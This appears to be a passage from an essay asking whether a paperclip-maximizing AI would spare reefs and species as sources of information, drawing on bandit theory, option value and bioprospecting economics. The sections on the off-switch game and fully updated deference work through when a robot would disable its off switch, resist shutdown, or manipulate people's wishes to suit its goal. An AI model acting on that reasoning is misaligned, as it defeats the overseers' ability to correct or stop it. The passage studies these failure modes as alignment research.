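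Wang, Audibert and Munos (2008), in *Algorithms for Infinitely Many-Armed Bandits*, allow good arms to be rarer. If the share of arms within a small distance ε of the best shrinks as ε^β, the number worth trying grows roughly as n^(β/(1+β)), at least for β of 1 or more. When arms are evenly spread, β is 1, which gives √n again. A complicated product may have a higher β because several things have to be right at once. For example, β is 5 if a cheesecake's shortfall is the sum of independent, evenly spread shortfalls in five ingredients. In a million plays, the agent should then try on the order of 100,000 recipes, compared with 1,000 when β is 1.

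Businesses face a much smaller version of the problem when they test two offers on some customers before giving everyone else the better one. *Test & Roll* (2018) finds that the most profitable test size grows with the square root of the number of customers, so a company with a hundred times as many customers should test on ten times as many people.

An agent that wants one superb thing instead of a large total would spend all its resources on trials. If it wanted to own the best cheesecake ever made and didn't care about the others, it would have no reason to save anything for later. Carpentier and Valko study this as the extreme bandit problem, in which only the single highest reward counts. Such an agent should also choose its sources differently. *Efficient Algorithms for Extreme Bandits* (2022) explains that ordinary bandit methods look for the arm with the highest average reward, while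 an extreme bandit method should look for the arm with the heaviest tail.

A mass producer should also care about tails while it is searching, because it will copy only its best find. Suppose one source gives designs with quality spread evenly between 0 and 10. The quality of designs from another follows a Pareto distribution with a minimum of 0.1 and a = 2, so it averages only 0.2. After a thousand trials, the best design from the second source has an expected quality of 5.6, compared with nearly 10 from the first. After ten thousand trials it is 17.7, which is above the first source's maximum of 10. An agent with a larger stock should therefore take more interest in sources that mostly give useless designs but occasionally give excellent ones. A reef full of unusual compounds might be one such source, though we can't infer from this whether the agent would sample it gently or grind it up.

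### Thinking instead of trying

Yudkowsky says that an agent may not need to explore by trial, since abstract thinking can be more efficient. For example, a good enough simulation of cheesecake might replace most of the tasting. To see how much matter this would save, suppose each trial uses c units of matter instead of 1.

With evenly spread quality, the agent should make about √(M/c) trials and use √(cM) units on them. If simulation cuts the matter needed per trial by a factor of 100, the agent makes ten times as many trials and uses a tenth as much matter on them. The saving is smaller with the bell curve, where cutting the matter per trial by a factor of a million reduces the share of a million-unit stock used on trials from 4.5% to 2%. With the Pareto distribution there is no saving, because the agent still uses M/(1 + a) units and runs more simulations.

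Simulation would reduce the damage caused by the trials themselves. If Russell's cancer-curing system could calculate how tumours respond to a drug, it would not need to induce them in people. But the simulations would need matter for computers, as in Minsky's example, and the agent would still use whatever the search left over for production. Simulating every trial in the cheesecake story would free only one galaxy in a billion, which the agent would also turn into cheesecake.

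An intelligent agent can also get by with fewer trials by learning from each one, whereas in these models each design is an unrelated draw. Weitzman lists such learning among his model's omissions. A cook who finds that more lemon improves one cheesecake has learned something about thousands of others, and can often test ingredients separately instead of having to get five choices right at once. The calculated searches are therefore probably too long for products whose parts can be understood separately.

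### If better designs never run out

A commenter on *In Praise of Boredom* objected that the paperclip maker settles into repetition only because Yudkowsky assumes an exhausted search space. The commenter argued that in a mostly unexplored space, any efficient optimizer would avoid repeating itself and so behave as if it were bored.

The space of designs may well be inexhaustible in practice. Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, treats ideas as combinations of ingredients, with 2^N possible recipes for N ingredients. With 300 ingredients there are about 10^90 recipes, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Most will be bad, and in this model the work of evaluating recipes limits progress.

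But the agent can stop before it has exhausted the space. Jones shows that after K random draws from any continuous distribution, the chance that the next one beats them all is about 1/K. In a million trials, about 14 designs would be the best so far when the agent tried them, and in a trillion trials, about 28. The reader is right about the search itself, since the cheesecake maker never repeats a recipe during it. When it stops, there may still be infinitely many better recipes, but finding one would use up more cheesecake than the recipe was worth.

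Which row of the table applies also depends on how much better designs can get. Jones compares two explanations of steady economic growth. A constant flow of valuable new ideas is enough if ideas have a Pareto tail, but the flow has to keep rising if the tail is thinner. Patents and academic publications have risen substantially, which he counts as evidence for thinner tails. The evidence is indirect, since changes in patent law and academic habits could also raise the counts. Paperclip designs also have limited room to improve, because a clip that holds paper needs some minimum of material. A paperclip maker near that limit would be closer to the first row of the table and would spend a tiny share of its stock on trials. A goal such as tastiness has no obvious limit of this kind.

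An agent with a fixed stock of matter must eventually stop searching, however many better designs remain. If matter kept arriving for ever, an agent that didn't discount the future could keep searching while it produced. Under the Pareto distribution, the best fixed share to spend on trials would again be 1/(1 + a). At a = 2, the agent would put a third of each delivery into trials and the rest into products.

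## The value of waiting before an irreversible step

The search models leave out the fact that grinding a living reef into gravel is irreversible. An agent that leaves the reef alone this year can still grind it up next year, so if it might learn in the meantime what a living reef is good for, it has a reason to wait.

Environmental economists worked out how strong the reason to wait is. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, asked when to develop a piece of wild land if nobody could later undo the development. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would cut through public forests. They showed that analysts who replace an uncertain future benefit with its expected value, as was usual, recommend irreversible steps too often. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and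 Option Value in Environmental Economics*, admits that he and generations of other cost-benefit analysts had done this. The result doesn't depend on a dislike of risk, so it applies to an agent that cares only about the expected number of paperclips.

### Convert or wait

Suppose the paperclip maker can convert a reef today into something worth 10 to it. If it waits one period, the conversion will be worth 9 in present value. There is a 0.1 probability that the reef will by then have proved to contain something worth 80 (72 in present value), such as a glue that only living animals can make. Otherwise the intact reef is worth nothing.

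If the agent had to decide for good today, it would compare 10 from converting with 0.1 × 72 = 7.2 from preserving, and it would convert. If it can wait and find out, it will keep the reef in the good case and convert it in the other. Waiting is therefore worth

0.1 × 72 + 0.9 × 9 = 7.2 + 8.1 = 15.3.

The quasi-option value is the gain from learning, given that the agent has kept the reef for now. An agent that waited but learned nothing would convert in the next period and get 9, so the quasi-option value here is 15.3 − 9 = 6.3. In general, it is the expected value of choosing after learning which option is better, minus the highest expected value the agent could get by choosing without learning. It can't be negative, for the same reason that the value of information can't.

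A positive quasi-option value isn't enough to make an agent wait, though. The second column of figures shows the same calculation with a probability of 0.01.

| What the agent does | Valuable with probability 0.1 | Valuable with probability 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Converts at once | 10 | 10 |
| Preserves for good | 7.2 | 0.72 |
| Waits, learns nothing, then converts | 9 | 9 |
| Waits, learns, then chooses | 15.3 | 9.63 |

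With the lower probability, the quasi-option value is still 0.63, but the agent should convert at once. *What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) distinguishes this measure from the option value that the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed for business investments. Dixit and Pindyck's value is the amount an agent gains from being able to postpone a choice instead of having to choose now or never. Their value is 5.3 in the first case and zero in the second. Fisher had argued that the two measures were equivalent, but the table supports Traeger's distinction.

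In this example, waiting is better than converting the reef immediately whenever the probability that the reef is valuable exceeds 1 in 63. If the agent discounted by only 1% a period instead of 10%, the threshold would fall to 1 in 693. A very patient agent would wait even if it thought the reef was almost certainly useless. This result is the best formal support for the prediction that an exploring maximizer would leave things alone.

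But it would leave them alone only for a while. In nine cases out of ten, the agent in the example learns that the reef is useless and converts it. The agent also has no reason to promise to preserve the reef. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, part of a guide to cost-benefit analysis, points out that waiting is better than committing to preservation forever if development might turn out better, because waiting keeps both choices open. In the reef example, a binding promise would reduce the value from 15.3 to 7.2.

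The agent may also be able to keep the information without keeping the reef. Suppose it could give up 1 unit of value to make a record that would let it produce the glue later if the glue proved valuable. Recording the reef and converting it at once would then be worth 10 − 1 + 7.2 = 16.2, which is more than waiting is worth. The record would have to preserve at least seven eighths of the reef's possible value for this plan to match waiting. Whether a record of a real reef could do that is mainly a biological question.

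### How long an agent would wait

In the example, one period of study is enough to show whether the reef contains the glue. Suppose instead that if the glue is there, each period has a 50% chance of finding it. Each failure then makes the agent less confident that the glue is there. If the agent starts with a probability of 0.1 that it is, and has a discount factor of 0.9, it would study the reef for two periods without success and then convert it. With a discount factor of 0.99 it would give up after six periods, and with 0.999 after nine. The most patient agent loses about a hundredth as much from each period of delay as the least patient, but it waits only four and a half times as long.

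The agent's patience alone delays the reef's destruction only briefly. The reef can survive indefinitely only if the agent keeps learning new things from it. That might happen if the ecosystem kept producing useful surprises, but a fixed list of compounds would eventually run out.

If an agent lost nothing by waiting, one more period of study would always look worthwhile, so it would never convert the reef. Yet waiting forever would give it only 0.1 × 80 = 8 in expectation, less than the 10 it could have had at the start. The agent would therefore have to commit to stopping at some point, even though stopping slightly later would always be better.

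In most practical cases, delay does have a downside. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, describes a firm that can build a widget factory for $800. The factory will make one widget a year, and a widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move to either $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there. At 10% interest, building now has a net value of $300. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386, so the firm should wait. If the factory cost less than $642, however, the firm should build at once, because losing the first year's sale would outweigh the benefit of knowing the price.

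Pindyck compares the firm's position to holding a financial option, which gives its owner the right, but not the duty, to buy a share later. Economists call the chance to make a physical investment later a real option. Building the factory "kills" the option, and Pindyck counts its lost value as part of the cost of building. He also notes that a firm may have to invest quickly to get in before a competitor. Similarly, if another machine were about to take the reef, the paperclip maker would gain nothing by leaving it there and would have to take it first or guard it.

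Delay can also cause irreversible losses. The OECD chapter makes this point about climate change, where waiting for better science avoids unrecoverable spending but lets warming continue. The theory favours whichever choice keeps more valuable options open, which is not always the one that leaves nature alone.

### What the agent has to do to learn

The reef example also assumes that the information arrives whether or not the agent touches the reef. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, call this independent learning and note that Arrow and Fisher assumed it. The agent can learn some things this way, for example when a chemist elsewhere discovers that a certain type of molecule makes good glue, but it can learn others only by taking a piece of the reef apart.

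Suppose the agent can discover the reef's value only by converting part of it, and that both the glue and the conversion value are spread evenly through the coral. Converting a tenth of the reef now and then choosing what to do with the rest is worth

1 + 0.9 × 15.3 = 14.77.

If a useful test destroyed half the reef, testing would be worth 12.65, which is still more than converting everything at once. Waiting without testing would teach the agent nothing and yield at most 9. The value of learning therefore leads the agent to destroy part of the reef, though it also gives the agent a reason to keep the sample as small as possible. If no test would work without destroying the whole reef, this argument for waiting fails.

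An agent that expects to learn more may also build more while it waits. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, discuss a firm that must buy its machines before it knows the price of its product but can hire workers afterwards. If workers are a poor substitute for machines, the firm should buy more machines when it expects to learn the price than when it doesn't, because it will need them if the price is high and can leave them idle if the price is low. Narain and colleagues argue that this case fits a suitably broad version of Arrow and Fisher's principle, and that the real exceptions are unusual. Even so, the firm buys more machines, and an agent that expected a major discovery might likewise convert more of its surroundings into equipment beforehand so that it could exploit the discovery at once.

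Few people have measured quasi-option value, so its practical importance is uncertain. The OECD chapter describes a study of tropical forests in Costa Rica by Bulte and colleagues (2002), who found that uncertainty justified conserving more forest. But uncertainty mattered considerably less than more ordinary questions, such as how to value the forest's benefits to the rest of the world.

The paperclip maker would not count that last item, because it waits only to keep its own options open. A government deciding whether to build through a forest is supposed to count what the forest is worth to walkers, loggers and people not yet born. But if the reef's glue were useful to boatbuilders and not for making paperclips, the paperclip maker would replace the 80 in the example with zero and convert the reef immediately.

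So the argument can give an agent reason to leave a reef intact for a long time only if the agent keeps learning from the reef, can't rebuild it or record what would be lost, and gives up little by waiting. Even then, the agent has reason to protect the reef only insofar as the reef may be useful to it.

### An agent that doesn't know its goal

Other people's options could matter more to an agent that aims to give people what they want but doesn't yet know what that is. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies whether such an agent would let people switch it off. In the paper's model, a robot is considering an action but doesn't know how good the action would be for a human. The robot can act without asking, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, the human can let it go ahead or switch it off.

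Suppose the robot is considering converting the reef. It thinks there is a 0.9 probability that the human would gain 10 from this, and a 0.1 probability that she would lose 40. Acting at once has an expected value of 9 − 4 = 5, and switching itself off has a value of 0. If the human knows what she wants and acts on it, she will allow the conversion only if it benefits her, so waiting has an expected value of 9 and the robot should leave its switch alone.

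Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this holds generally. If the human always chooses correctly, bypassing her is never better for the robot, and it is strictly worse if the robot thinks the action might be either good or bad. They compare the result to the theorem that information never has negative expected value, since the robot learns from the human's decision whether the action is good. A lightning strike could also switch the robot off, but the robot would learn nothing about the action from it, so it would have reason to protect itself against lightning.

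The robot has less reason to wait if the human makes mistakes. If she chose wrongly with probability e, whether or not the conversion was good, waiting would be worth 9 − 13e, which is more than the 5 from acting at once as long as e is below about 31%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a more realistic model, in which the human is more likely to make a mistake when little is at stake. Their example of a human the robot shouldn't obey is a toddler alone in a self-driving car that has a big red off switch.

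Making the robot extremely uncertain doesn't solve this, because a robot with no idea what people want can't do much for them. Even a sensible degree of uncertainty may not make it defer if it knows things the human doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an assistant that has some code for deleting files. The human knows which version of the operating system she has, and the assistant knows which version the code is for. Code for the new version would crash a computer running the old one, while code for the old version would just fail to delete the files on a computer running the new one. The best plan for both of them is that the assistant runs old-version code without asking and asks only about new-version code. This has an expected value of 1.75, compared with 1 if it always asks.

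Garber and colleagues also prove that the assistant can always defer without loss if the human knows everything the assistant knows, and that it never needs to defer if it knows everything the human knows. Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the assistant defer less often.

### An agent that will learn its goal later

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) considers an agent that starts with only a list of possible objectives and their probabilities. People later tell it which objective is correct. A restaurant is in much the same position before its customers order, and it benefits from stocking ingredients for many dishes.

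Turner proves that the agent's best plan balances two aims. The agent collects reward according to the average of the possible objectives until people tell it which one to pursue, and it tries to be in a state, when they do, from which it could do well at whichever one they name. Turner defines the agent's power in a state as how well it could do from there, averaged over the possible objectives. If the agent has a fixed probability of learning its objective each period, that probability determines how much weight it gives to power.

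Suppose people are equally likely to want paperclips, fish or a reef to visit, and an agent will find out which next period. If the reef is still there, the agent can provide any of the three, for a present value of 9. Turning the reef into paperclips today would yield 10 if people wanted paperclips and nothing otherwise, or 3.3 on average, so the agent should wait. Unlike the original paperclip maker, it preserves the reef partly because people might want it.

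It would do this only if a living reef mattered to some objective on its list. If every possible objective were to make a different steel product, the agent could keep all its options open while grinding up the coral. Turner also warns that an agent that preserves its own power may prevent people from correcting it. His proof avoids this problem by assuming that the agent's actions don't affect when people reveal the objective. In practice, an agent might be able to hurry people, delay them or influence their answer.

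### Once people have nothing left to teach

The agents that defer to people or preserve a reef for them do so because they still have something to learn. *The Off-Switch Game* mentions a weakness in this arrangement. In the model, the robot can learn what the human wants only from her decision. If it had other sources, it might disable its off switch, learn from them, and then decide for itself.

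In the reef example, suppose the robot could keep the human away from the switch and learn her wishes for certain by studying her for one period. At a discount factor of 0.9, disabling the switch and studying her would be worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. If she makes the wrong choice 10% of the time, waiting for her decision is worth only 7.7, so the robot should disable the switch. At a discount factor of 0.99, it should disable the switch if she makes the wrong choice more than 0.7% of the time. Greater patience therefore makes the agent less willing to defer to people here, although it protected the reef in the first example.

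*Problem of fully updated deference* develops this into a general objection. An agent uncertain about its goal does better to learn what it can from people and then pursue the goal itself than to let them shut it down. Once it has "fully updated", meaning that it has taken into account all the evidence it can get, it has no reason to defer. An agent intelligent enough to foresee this may resist shutdown from the beginning so that it can act on what it will learn.

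According to *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), Yudkowsky's organisation, MIRI, raised the objection against the research programme of CHAI, Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley. The essay illustrates it with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour but isn't sure which colour that is. This uncertainty about its goal gives the AI a reason to consult people, but once it knows the colour, it will still make the paperclips.

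The obvious repairs don't work well. If designers made the agent believe that it couldn't learn its goal by watching people, it would also have no reason to expect people to pursue that goal effectively after shutting it down. If the agent kept some uncertainty that no evidence could resolve, it would act on the average of the remaining possibilities, as if that average were its fixed goal.

The objection matters less if the agent ends up with the right goal. An agent that correctly learned that people wanted to keep the reef would keep it without needing to be told. *Problem of fully updated deference* accepts that a starting point from which an agent would reliably learn what people truly value would solve most of the overall problem. The objection is more serious when the truth isn't among the possibilities the agent considers or when the agent misreads the evidence, which is also when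 people would most want the off switch to work.

Another possible reply is that people never run out of things to teach an agent, because their wishes keep changing. The restless bandit partly supports this. An agent would have to keep consulting people whose wishes changed unpredictably, just as it has to keep checking an arm whose rewards change. It might also keep reefs, forests and much else in case people came to want them.

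But the restless bandit also showed how much an agent can gain by stopping an arm from changing. An agent that scores well whenever people get what they currently want could gain by making their wishes more stable or easier to satisfy. If it could persuade people to prefer paperclips to reefs, it could use the coral and still satisfy them. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) describes an agent that learns its values from new information as selecting its future values. If the agent can influence that information, it may be able to select values that suit it.

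If designers told the agent to satisfy the wishes people have today, it would gain nothing by changing those wishes. But later changes in what people want would not matter to it either, so people would again become useless to it once it had learned enough. Designers could instead tell it to satisfy the wishes people would have had without its influence. It would then have a reason to keep learning from people and not to manipulate them. But it would have to work out what uninfluenced people would want in a world it had already changed, and one way to find out would be to study some people while isolating them from anything that could disturb them.

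## Whether diverse structures are worth keeping as sources of information

The agent in the waiting example knew of one reef, which had a one in ten chance of holding something valuable. An agent that knew of a thousand reefs, or of a thousand species on one reef, would also have to consider how much value each adds to the rest. If two species make the same glue, an agent looking for glue gains hardly anything from having both instead of one. Economists have calculated what one more species is worth to a searcher, mostly to find out whether the search for new drugs could pay for protecting rainforests.

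### How much one more species adds

Thirteen years after his paper on Pandora's boxes, Weitzman (1992) proposed a way to measure the diversity of any collection, starting from how much each pair of its members differs. He applied it to the world's fifteen species of crane in *What to Preserve* (1993), using differences between their DNA as distances. One species alone scores 680, which is the crane family's distance from its nearest outside relative. A second species adds its distance from the first. The hooded crane is only 7 from the Eurasian crane, so those two score 687 together. The sandhill crane is 114 from the Eurasian crane, so that pair scores 794. For a larger collection S, the diversity V(S) is the highest value, over all members i, of

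V(S without i) + distance from i to its closest relative in S.

Weitzman shows that his measure of a collection's diversity equals the total length of the branches in its family tree. When a species dies out, diversity falls by roughly the length of its branch.

The last survivor of a lineage is therefore worth much more than one of several. The two African crowned cranes are a distance of 86 from each other and at least 336 from every other crane, so losing one reduces diversity by about 86 and losing both reduces it by more than 400. Weitzman put the chance of extinction in the wild within 50 years at 19% for the black crowned crane and 6% for the grey. If a conservationist could move one percentage point of survival from the black to the grey, the chance that both survive would fall from 76.14% to 76%, and the chance of losing both would fall from 1.14% to 1%. The second change matters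 more, so making the safer species even safer would raise expected diversity.

In *The Noah's Ark Problem* (1998), Weitzman treats species as libraries that hold some of the same books, and asks which ones Noah should load when the ark can't take them all. Boarding improves a species' chance of survival, and the best plan gives some species the most protection available and the rest the least. Marginal Revolution's *Marty Weitzman’s Noah’s Ark Problem* (2019) describes two species with survival chances of 0.99 and 0.01, where the same money could raise either by 0.01. The shared books are lost only if both species die out. Helping the first species cuts that risk by 0.0099, while helping the second cuts it by only 0.0001. If each species has the same number of unique books, Noah should therefore help the safer one.

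Weitzman's approximate rule ranks species by

(distinctiveness + usefulness) × gain in survival chance ÷ cost.

Anyone who values diversity for its own sake values distinctiveness directly. Baum and Owe (2022), in *On the Intrinsic Value of Diversity*, conclude that many kinds of diversity have intrinsic value, though perhaps not much compared with other things. A paperclip maker values distinctiveness only as a clue to where it might find useful information it lacks. If no crane can help with paperclips, even the most unusual crane has no value to it.

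The rule also treats each species as if it lived alone. Courtois, Figuieres and Mulier (2014), in *Conservation Priorities when Species Interact*, say this assumption suits a zoo or a gene bank better than a living ecosystem. If a predator and its prey are about equally valuable, the prey should be protected first, because protecting it helps both. An agent that wanted one sponge from a reef might have to keep much of the reef to feed it, but might also clear away whatever competes with the sponge.

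### The thousandth lead

Simpson, Sedjo and Reid (1996), in *Valuing Biodiversity for Use in Pharmaceutical Research*, asked what a drug company would pay to keep one more species in existence. Suppose each species has the same independent probability p of containing the lead the company wants. Finding the lead is worth R, each test costs c, and the company stops at its first success. If n other species exist, one more matters only when all n have failed, so it is worth

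(pR − c)(1 − p)^n.

The table uses p = 0.01, R = 1,000 and c = 1.

| Other species | What they are worth together | What one more is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9 |
| 10 | 86 | 8.1 |
| 100 | 571 | 3.3 |
| 500 | 894 | 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 900 | 0.0004 |

The searcher could lose half of a thousand species and be only about 6 worse off. With a thousand other species to test, one more is worth at most 0.14, whatever the hit rate p. Simpson (1997) explains why in *Biodiversity Prospecting*. If useful compounds are common, some other species will have what the searcher needs, just as tea and coffee both contain caffeine. If they are so rare that no two species share one, then probably no species has what the searcher needs.

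The formula gives an agent a reason to stop before converting everything, since each loss makes the surviving species more valuable. Suppose the agent could convert any species' habitat into something worth 1. Out of a thousand species, it would keep 219 and convert 781. If conversion yielded only 0.1, it would keep 448. However, it would keep them only until it had tested them or found its lead. A new question would make the survivors useful again, so the value of keeping them depends heavily on how many questions the agent has. It would take about 2,600 separate searches of this kind to make the thousandth species worth 1.

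### From species to hectares

Simpson and colleagues assumed 250,000 plant species, a hit rate of 1 in 83,000, a payoff of $450 million and ten or eleven searches a year. On those figures, one more species adds about $90 to the value of each search, or roughly $9,400 over all future searches at 10% interest. Preserving one more hectare in Western Ecuador, the richest region they considered, saves only about 0.002 of a species, so the hectare is worth about $21 to drug companies. Simpson and Craft (1996), in *The Social Value of Using Biodiversity in New Pharmaceutical Product Research*, found that for drug research even a catastrophic decline in biodiversity would bring negligible losses compared with world production.

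Rausser and Small (1999), in *Valuing Research Leads*, objected that nobody searches in random order. Biologists know, for example, that plants in deserts, rainforests and coral reefs have especially strong chemical defences, and that frogs, which have no hard shell, tend to secrete toxins. A searcher who can tell which leads are promising will pay extra for them. Suppose we add a species with a 50% chance of success to the thousand in the table. Without it, the searcher expects to make about 100 tests. Testing it first adds one test and has an even chance of saving those 100, so the promising species is worth 49 tests, while an ordinary one is worth 0.0004.

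Almost all of the 49 comes from avoided testing costs. The promising species would still be worth about 49 if the prize were ten times larger, but only 4.9 if tests were ten times cheaper. Rausser and Small prove a general version of this result. It weakens the case for keeping the reef, because a capable agent that could test compounds cheaply, say by calculation, would have less use for a place where good compounds are easy to find.

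Rausser and Small used their own figures to value a hectare in Western Ecuador at $9,177, more than 400 times the earlier estimate, and attributed the difference to better-informed search. Costello and Ward (2007), in *Search, bioprospecting, and biodiversity conservation*, traced the difference to another cause.

| What Rausser and Small did differently | Effect on the value of a hectare |
|---|---|
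| Counted 39,605 species instead of 250,000 | × 12.5 |
| Let species numbers rise in proportion to area | × 4 |
| Assumed 26 searches a year | × 2.5 |
| Assumed cheaper tests | × 2.5 |
| Made a small coding error in discounting | × 1.1 |
| Let the hit rate vary between regions | × 1.2 |
| Tested the best leads first | × 1.04 |

Even testing the worst land first would have given $8,455. Costello and Ward then looked for defensible values for every input and got a mean of $1.23 a hectare for the most species-rich region on Earth. The mean rose to $14 when they assumed that some species were far more promising than others and that the searcher tested those first. They doubt that either figure would lead companies to conserve much land. The figure would rise to about $700 if most plant species died out and only 62,500 remained.

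### What changes when the stakes are larger

A mass producer could gain far more from a discovery than the few hundred million dollars a drug company gains. Whether that larger gain would justify keeping the last species depends on why the species was worth so little to the drug company.

If the species was redundant, a larger prize helps surprisingly little. At p = 0.01, the value of one more species shrinks exponentially, by 1% with each species added. Raising the prize from 1,000 to a trillion would multiply that value by about a billion, but about 2,100 additional species would bring it back down to 0.0004. If the species was only unpromising, a larger prize matters a great deal. With a hit rate of one in a million, a prize of a trillion and a thousand other species, one more is worth about a million. An agent with an enormous future would therefore have the most reason to spare things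 that probably hold nothing useful but might hold something found nowhere else.

This argument for keeping the reef is stronger than the drug studies suggest, but however valuable the reef's information might be, the argument also depends on three conditions. The reef must hold useful information that the agent can't get elsewhere. The agent must be unable to copy that information, or the reef must keep producing more. And leaving the reef undisturbed must be the best way to learn from it.

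### Can the agent get the information elsewhere?

Even a compound that seems unique may have a substitute. Drug makers first extracted the cancer drug taxol from the Pacific yew, but the Himalayan yew later became the main source, according to Rausser and Small. Simpson and Sedjo (1996), in *Investments in Biodiversity Prospecting and Incentives for Conservation*, thought synthetic chemists were unlikely to match the inventiveness found in nature. If an agent could match it, every molecule the agent might design would count among the n alternatives.

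The reef has one advantage over a list of possible molecules. Its compounds have survived millions of years of trials in living bodies, while most random molecules would do nothing. But those trials selected for what helps a sponge avoid being eaten, so the compounds are useful for designing poisons and underwater glues but of little use for making steel wire. An agent could learn more from animals the more closely its goal resembles the problems they face.

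### Recording a reef instead of keeping it

An agent could save space by copying the books in Weitzman's libraries and pulling down the buildings. This is easy for DNA. At a billion letters a species and two bits a letter, the genomes of ten thousand species take up 2.5 terabytes, which fits on a single hard disk. The agent would lose whatever isn't in the DNA, such as the microbes living in each coral, the way the animals depend on one another, and the working cells needed to turn a genome back into an animal.

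A tonne of coral skeleton contains about 3 × 10^28 atoms. Even if the agent could record the position of each atom using just one atom of storage, a complete record would contain as many atoms as the coral. Any worthwhile record therefore has to leave things out, and the agent must choose what to leave out before it knows what it will later want to ask. The original coral can help answer questions that nobody had thought of when the agent found it.

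An agent that values a reef as a source of information may only need to keep specimens. A few frozen fragments of each species, with the DNA and a map of the lagoon, might answer most later questions and would fit in a warehouse. The agent would still want to keep the whole reef alive if it expected questions about how the parts work together, or if it doubted that it could revive the fragments.

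### Systems that have to run

A reef also changes, so a record made today won't show what it does next century. If the agent could simulate the reef, it could find out without waiting. But some systems allow no shortcut. In the Game of Life, for example, no general method can tell what an arbitrary pattern will eventually do without, in effect, running it. People sometimes take this unpredictability as a reason for a machine to leave complex things alone.

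It shows only that something has to run, and that could be a copy in a computer. The original has an advantage when it uses fewer resources to produce its own future than any available simulation would. A reef runs on sunlight and needs no extra space, while a detailed simulation might need more hardware than the lagoon could hold. A coarse simulation would need far less, and the agent could run it a thousand times with different starting conditions, which it can't do with the reef.

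Measurement error also limits what the agent can predict by simulating the reef. Suppose small errors in its description of the reef doubled every day. A description accurate to one part in a million would be useless for predicting details after about 20 days, and one a thousand times more accurate would add only about ten more. The agent could not then predict where a particular fish will be next year. It could still predict what such fish usually do, which is all a paperclip maker looking for glue needs. The exact future of one reef matters only to an agent whose goal depends on that reef.

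Simulation therefore threatens the reef most where the agent already understands how the reef works. The agent still needs the real reef to find out what to simulate in the parts it doesn't understand. But each discovery improves the simulation and makes the reef less necessary, unless the animals change faster than the agent learns.

### Would the agent leave it alone?

An agent that needs living coral may still learn more by disturbing it. A biologist who wants to know which gene an animal uses to make glue will breed the animal, remove genes one at a time, and change its food and temperature. Watching a wild lagoon is slower, because many things change at once and nobody chose them to answer the question. A wild reef is more useful for raising questions the agent hadn't thought to ask, but a sample of the reef might do that nearly as well as the whole.

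Experience with people supports this. Issues in Science and Technology's *The Price of Biodiversity* describes a programme that sold tagua nuts, or vegetable ivory, to make standing forest profitable. Harvesters weeded out the species they had no use for, and a typical tagua stand came to look little like the original forest. The article adds that almost anything worth harvesting from a wild forest is more profitable to cultivate there after removing its competitors. It also reports that most of the money from the drug company Merck's well-known agreement with Costa Rica's biodiversity institute covered the cost of processing samples, which gave nobody much reason to preserve the forest.

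If an agent gave each of the three conditions an even chance (that the information is unique, that a record or simulation won't do, and that leaving the reef alone is the best way to learn), the reef would have a one in eight chance of being worth leaving alone as a source of information. That could easily be enough reason to spare it if Christiano is right about how little an agent gains by converting a living planet. The agent could also put off the decision by converting the lifeless planets first and studying the reef in the meantime. But by the time it had used up the lifeless planets, it would probably have learned most of what it wanted to know about the reef.

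### Variety that the agent makes itself

Exploration often needs variety, but an agent can create new variety instead of preserving what was there before. It can breed new corals, design new molecules or build factories that each work differently. Costello and Ward note that a searcher who wants one fixed prize should test leads in order of probability of success per unit of cost, and an agent could use this rule to choose between its own creations and wild species.

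Suppose an agent needs one success, worth 1,000. Testing a wild species costs 1 and has a 1% chance of success, while testing a designed one costs 2 and has a 5% chance, or 2.5% per unit of cost. If the agent can make as many designs as it likes, it will never test the wild species, which is then worth nothing to it. If the wild species had a 3% chance, the agent would test it first, but having it would raise the expected gain after testing costs by only 0.2, from 960 to 960.2.

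People who value biodiversity often don't think of existing and new species as interchangeable. Baum and Owe discuss Boldt's (2013) proposal that awe gives us a reason to protect existing biodiversity but not to create more with advanced biotechnology. An agent that wants only information has no such preference for existing species. Weitzman's measure doesn't distinguish between them either, since it depends only on the differences within a collection. A machine could destroy every animal on Earth without lowering the score if it replaced them with equally varied robots.

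*Let's make paperclips!*, an essay by the computer scientist Arun, challenges the usual picture of a dead world full of wire. Making paperclips on a vast scale would take mining, energy, missions to other planets and a lot of science. Arun thinks creative work might also require play and art. A central controller might deliberately run machines with different software so that their approaches compete, and the machines could develop something that works like friendship, tribalism or hatred. Humans might no longer exist in this world. Arun compares this with evolution, in which a simple tendency to replicate eventually produced music and everything else that people value.

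How long such a culture would last depends on whether it has a controller. Without one, Arun expects natural selection to favour machines that put more resources into copying themselves and fewer into paperclips, until making paperclips is only a leftover behaviour. That world might be rich and varied for a long time, but by then no maximizer would be running it. With a controller, he expects something more like a single body, in which a few rogue machines survive as cancers do because removing them all would take too much effort. Their variety would come from imperfect control rather than from the controller keeping them to learn from.

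A controller would deliberately maintain only the variety that helps its search, and Yudkowsky's argument about boredom applies directly to that variety. Once further search wasn't worth the resources, the controller would have no more use for competing approaches than for new recipes, and it could give every machine the best software it had found. Arun's comparison with evolution is weaker here, because evolution has no stock of resources to divide and doesn't stop once it has searched enough. He is more persuasive about the period before the controller stops searching, which could last millions of years if the problems were hard, though that would give little reassurance to anyone living on or near the reef.

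### People as a historical record

A new design can't replace an old original as evidence about the past. A newly bred coral may supply a better glue, but it is no evidence of how the old coral evolved. An agent might want such evidence to predict other civilizations it could meet, or to understand how its own makers came to build it. Some people have therefore suggested that aims shared by almost any agent would be enough to save some humans, to preserve the historical record.

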